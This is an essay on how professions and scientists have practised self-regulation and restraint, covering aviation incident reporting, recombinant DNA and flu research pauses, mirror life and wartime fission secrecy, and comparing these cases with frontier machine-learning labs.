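On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but NASA (2021) says there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

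The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules for pilots and punishes those who break them. In 1975 it invited people to report incidents, but received no reports in six months, according to *Secret is safe*, an article by the American pilots' association AOPA. NASA says the FAA had promised that reports would be confidential and wouldn't lead to punishment, so pilots apparently didn't trust the promise. They had a reason not to, as *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier joint study of near-collisions in which participants believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out their data.

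The pilots' union said the reports could not go to the FAA. The FAA therefore agreed to fund a new system and grant immunity, and NASA, which has no power over pilots, would collect and analyse the reports. Pilots' and controllers' organisations negotiated small changes and then urged their members to take part. The system began in April 1976.

Suppose a pilot in 1977 flew at the wrong altitude because a chart was confusing, and reported it to NASA within five days. A lawyer or pilot on NASA's staff checked whether the report described a crime or an accident, which the system did not protect. An analyst could phone for details, then removed the reporting pilot's name, usually aiming to do so within 72 hours. NASA returned the part of the form with the name on it as proof of the report. If the FAA learned of the mistake from another source, it normally could not punish anyone involved. NASA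 could meanwhile warn the chart's makers.

In 1979 the head of the FAA tried to end what he called blanket immunity, because it made the rules hard to enforce. Pilots' groups and members of Congress objected, and he settled for a compromise. FAA staff were largely unconvinced that the reports had made flying safer, while most of the aviation community thought they had. Any crashes the reports prevented are hard to count, but the reports helped to establish clearer wording for the kind of clearance that had confused the TWA crew. They also contributed to the rule that pilots avoid unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight.

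*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes a rise from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000, and in 2017 there were 94,302. About 42% of the reports involved no rule violation, so immunity can't be the only reason people file them. Many presumably want someone to fix a hazard.

European experience also shows how easily people stop reporting. In 1998 an airliner taking off from Amsterdam had to brake when its pilots saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Dutch prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court. The court did not punish them, but reports from controllers fell by half, according to Moxon. In 2001 Denmark instead made reporting compulsory, gave people who reported protection from punishment, and made it an offence to reveal who they were (SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* describes the law). According to a paper submitted to ICAO, the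 UN's aviation agency, reporting had clearly improved after two years.

An AI version would need a recipient that can't fire or prosecute anyone, and a law protecting the people who report to it. Employees would also have to trust that protection. The Dutch case suggests that one frightening example can do lasting damage even if the courts are lenient, so the dismissals at OpenAI are worrying whether or not they were justified.

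### Biologists who stopped before they knew

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a doctoral student of Paul Berg at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

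In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards. The first would create bacteria with new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Many researchers protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

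About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, along with lawyers and journalists. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions that matched the risk of each experiment. Some experiments would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its grants, so a university biologist who ignored them could lose funding. Companies without these grants could choose whether to follow the rules.

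Nobody could have enforced the original pause, but it was easy to keep. It lasted about seven months and covered a narrow set of experiments that only a small number of laboratories could do. Several of the people who asked for it were leaders in the technique, so they were pausing their own work too. The feared outbreaks never came, perhaps because the precautions worked or because the danger was small, and the authorities later relaxed the rules considerably. According to Distillations, when an interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he would do the same again, he said he didn't know.

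Flu researchers stopped later and under more pressure. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. A US government advisory board asked the teams to leave details out of their papers that might help someone repeat the work, though it later accepted revised versions. In January 2012, 39 researchers announced a 60-day pause in this type of research, but the pause lasted about a year.

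The voluntary pause delayed further work and gave governments time to write rules, but the central experiments were already finished, and both papers came out during it. Many of the researchers wanted to continue and did so where the rules allowed. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some research of this kind for three years.

Biologists have tried to act much earlier on mirror life. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and all known life builds its proteins mostly from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates and people who had hoped to make mirror cells, argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless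 new evidence showed they were safe.

The scientists who proposed not creating mirror bacteria thought such bacteria were at least ten years away. Restraint is easy at this stage because nobody has to abandon a product or a nearly finished experiment, and the proposal still allows research on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs. The agreement has therefore hardly been tested. It will be harder to keep if mirror bacteria become easy to make or profitable to sell.

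### The fission secret

Physicists had less time. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus and release energy. If the split also releases new neutrons, they may split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. If each split causes 1.1 more on average, the number of splits grows about 14,000-fold in 100 generations, but if each causes only 0.9, the reaction dies out. In early 1939 nobody knew how many neutrons each split released, and this would determine whether nuclear power, and perhaps a bomb, was possible.

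Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had feared a nuclear bomb for years and had suggested in 1935 that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that when Szilard tried to put this into practice, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and regarded publication as part of scientific morality.

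In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the rival team in Paris. He said that physicists might agree on secrecy and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own work on fission, but not secrecy. No cable arrived for weeks, so the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

By then the Columbia physicists had found the same thing. German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands on 15 March, and a few days later Szilard and his friend Edward Teller outvoted Fermi, who agreed to delay publication. Szilard's circle then cabled Paris with an offer. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing, so authors would keep the credit for being first. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Leading British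 physicists agreed to help, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

Joliot's team refused, for several reasons:

- Joliot believed in open science, and his team thought a bomb was many years away if it was possible at all.
- The offer seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. The French might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr.
- They doubted that everyone would comply. If another team published first, they could lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power.
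- An American news agency had wrongly reported that a Washington group had already found the same neutrons, so the secret seemed to be out.

Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, attributes the refusal to a letter that an American journal published before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart's explanation is probably more reliable, because he used both sides' correspondence and interviews with participants.

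On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments, and Soviet scientists may have done so for the same reason.

A second attempt worked much better. After war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, so only those in neutral countries still had to agree. Szilard held back his own paper on reactors. Columbia's George Pegram persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so the result meant carbon would work. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and gave up on using carbon. Weart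 thinks Fermi might conceivably have changed the course of the war if he had published.

American officials refused to censor fission research and told physicists to do it themselves. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a result that pointed towards plutonium, which could be used in bombs, without realising its importance. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, had begun asking journal editors to send him every paper on fission. His committee decided which to hold back and promised to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, 18 months before the United States entered the war.

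The German advance through France made physicists much more willing to cooperate, but Breit's method also helped. Nearly all important American papers passed through a few journals, so he did not have to persuade each laboratory separately. He also preserved authors' credit, though young scientists still lost publications when they needed them most. Szilard had suggested paying them extra to compensate. The agreement covered only what physicists published, not what they built. It also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that well-known names had vanished from the journals and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb.

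### What made restraint last

The table compares these cases with machine learning. "Cost" means the cost to the people who had to hold back.

| | Medicine | Engineering | Aviation reporting | Biology | Physics, 1939–40 | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry control | Licence | Licence, with many exemptions | Licences for pilots and controllers | Degrees, jobs and grants | Degrees, jobs and rare equipment | Degrees and jobs, but no licence |
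| Enforcement | Boards and courts | Boards, for those who need a licence | Strict rules on who may punish | Peers at first, later funders | None at first, then journal editors | Conferences over papers, employers over staff |
| Outside legal backing | Strong | Strong for buildings, very weak for software | Strong | None for the 1974 pause, grant rules from 1976 | None until the government took over | Limited and recent |
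| Cost of restraint | Often high | Moderate | Low | Low in 1974 and for mirror life, higher for flu | High in 1939, lower in 1940 | Low for a checklist, very high for a frontier lab |
| Number of actors | Very many | Very many | Very many | Few laboratories | Few laboratories | Very many researchers, few frontier labs |

In these cases, self-regulation has generally held best where there were few actors, where restraint required little sacrifice, or where the state enforced it. When biologists paused research in 1974, few laboratories were involved and they gave up little. Medicine has a huge number of practitioners, and its rules often require them to give up income, but they can lose their legal right to practise.

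That generalisation offers three alternatives, so it is easy to satisfy, and some failures satisfy it too. In early 1939 only two groups in the world were doing the crucial experiment on neutrons, and they couldn't agree. Texas had the power to license engineers, but its law exempted most of the people who wrote software. The FAA's first reporting programme had state backing and required little of pilots, but nobody used it.

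Distrust explains two of these failures. The French doubted that other physicists would keep quiet, and pilots doubted that the FAA would keep its promise. In both cases, people began to cooperate after someone changed the arrangement or the circumstances to make taking part less risky. A more accurate version would add that participants must expect the others to keep to the agreement.

There are few frontier labs, which should help them agree. But a long pause could cost each of them billions of dollars, they can't easily check on one another, and no law requires them all to stop. Their position is closer to the physicists' in 1939 than to the biologists' in 1974. The short training pauses of 2026 don't contradict this, since each company chose its own terms and soon resumed training. The labs also have no equivalent of Breit's journals, because they can build and sell a model without publishing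 anything.

These comparisons also rely heavily on famous cases, and people tend to remember successes such as Asilomar. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to make babies until there was wide agreement that it was safe and acceptable. Three years later He Jiankui, a researcher in China, announced that he had done it. Most of his colleagues had followed the norm, but one person could still break it, and a Chinese court imprisoned him only afterwards.

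Other agreements may have failed so quietly that no historian wrote about them. A fairer study would list every public call for restraint that scientists made over, say, fifty years, then check which ones others followed. It would probably find a lower success rate than these cases suggest.
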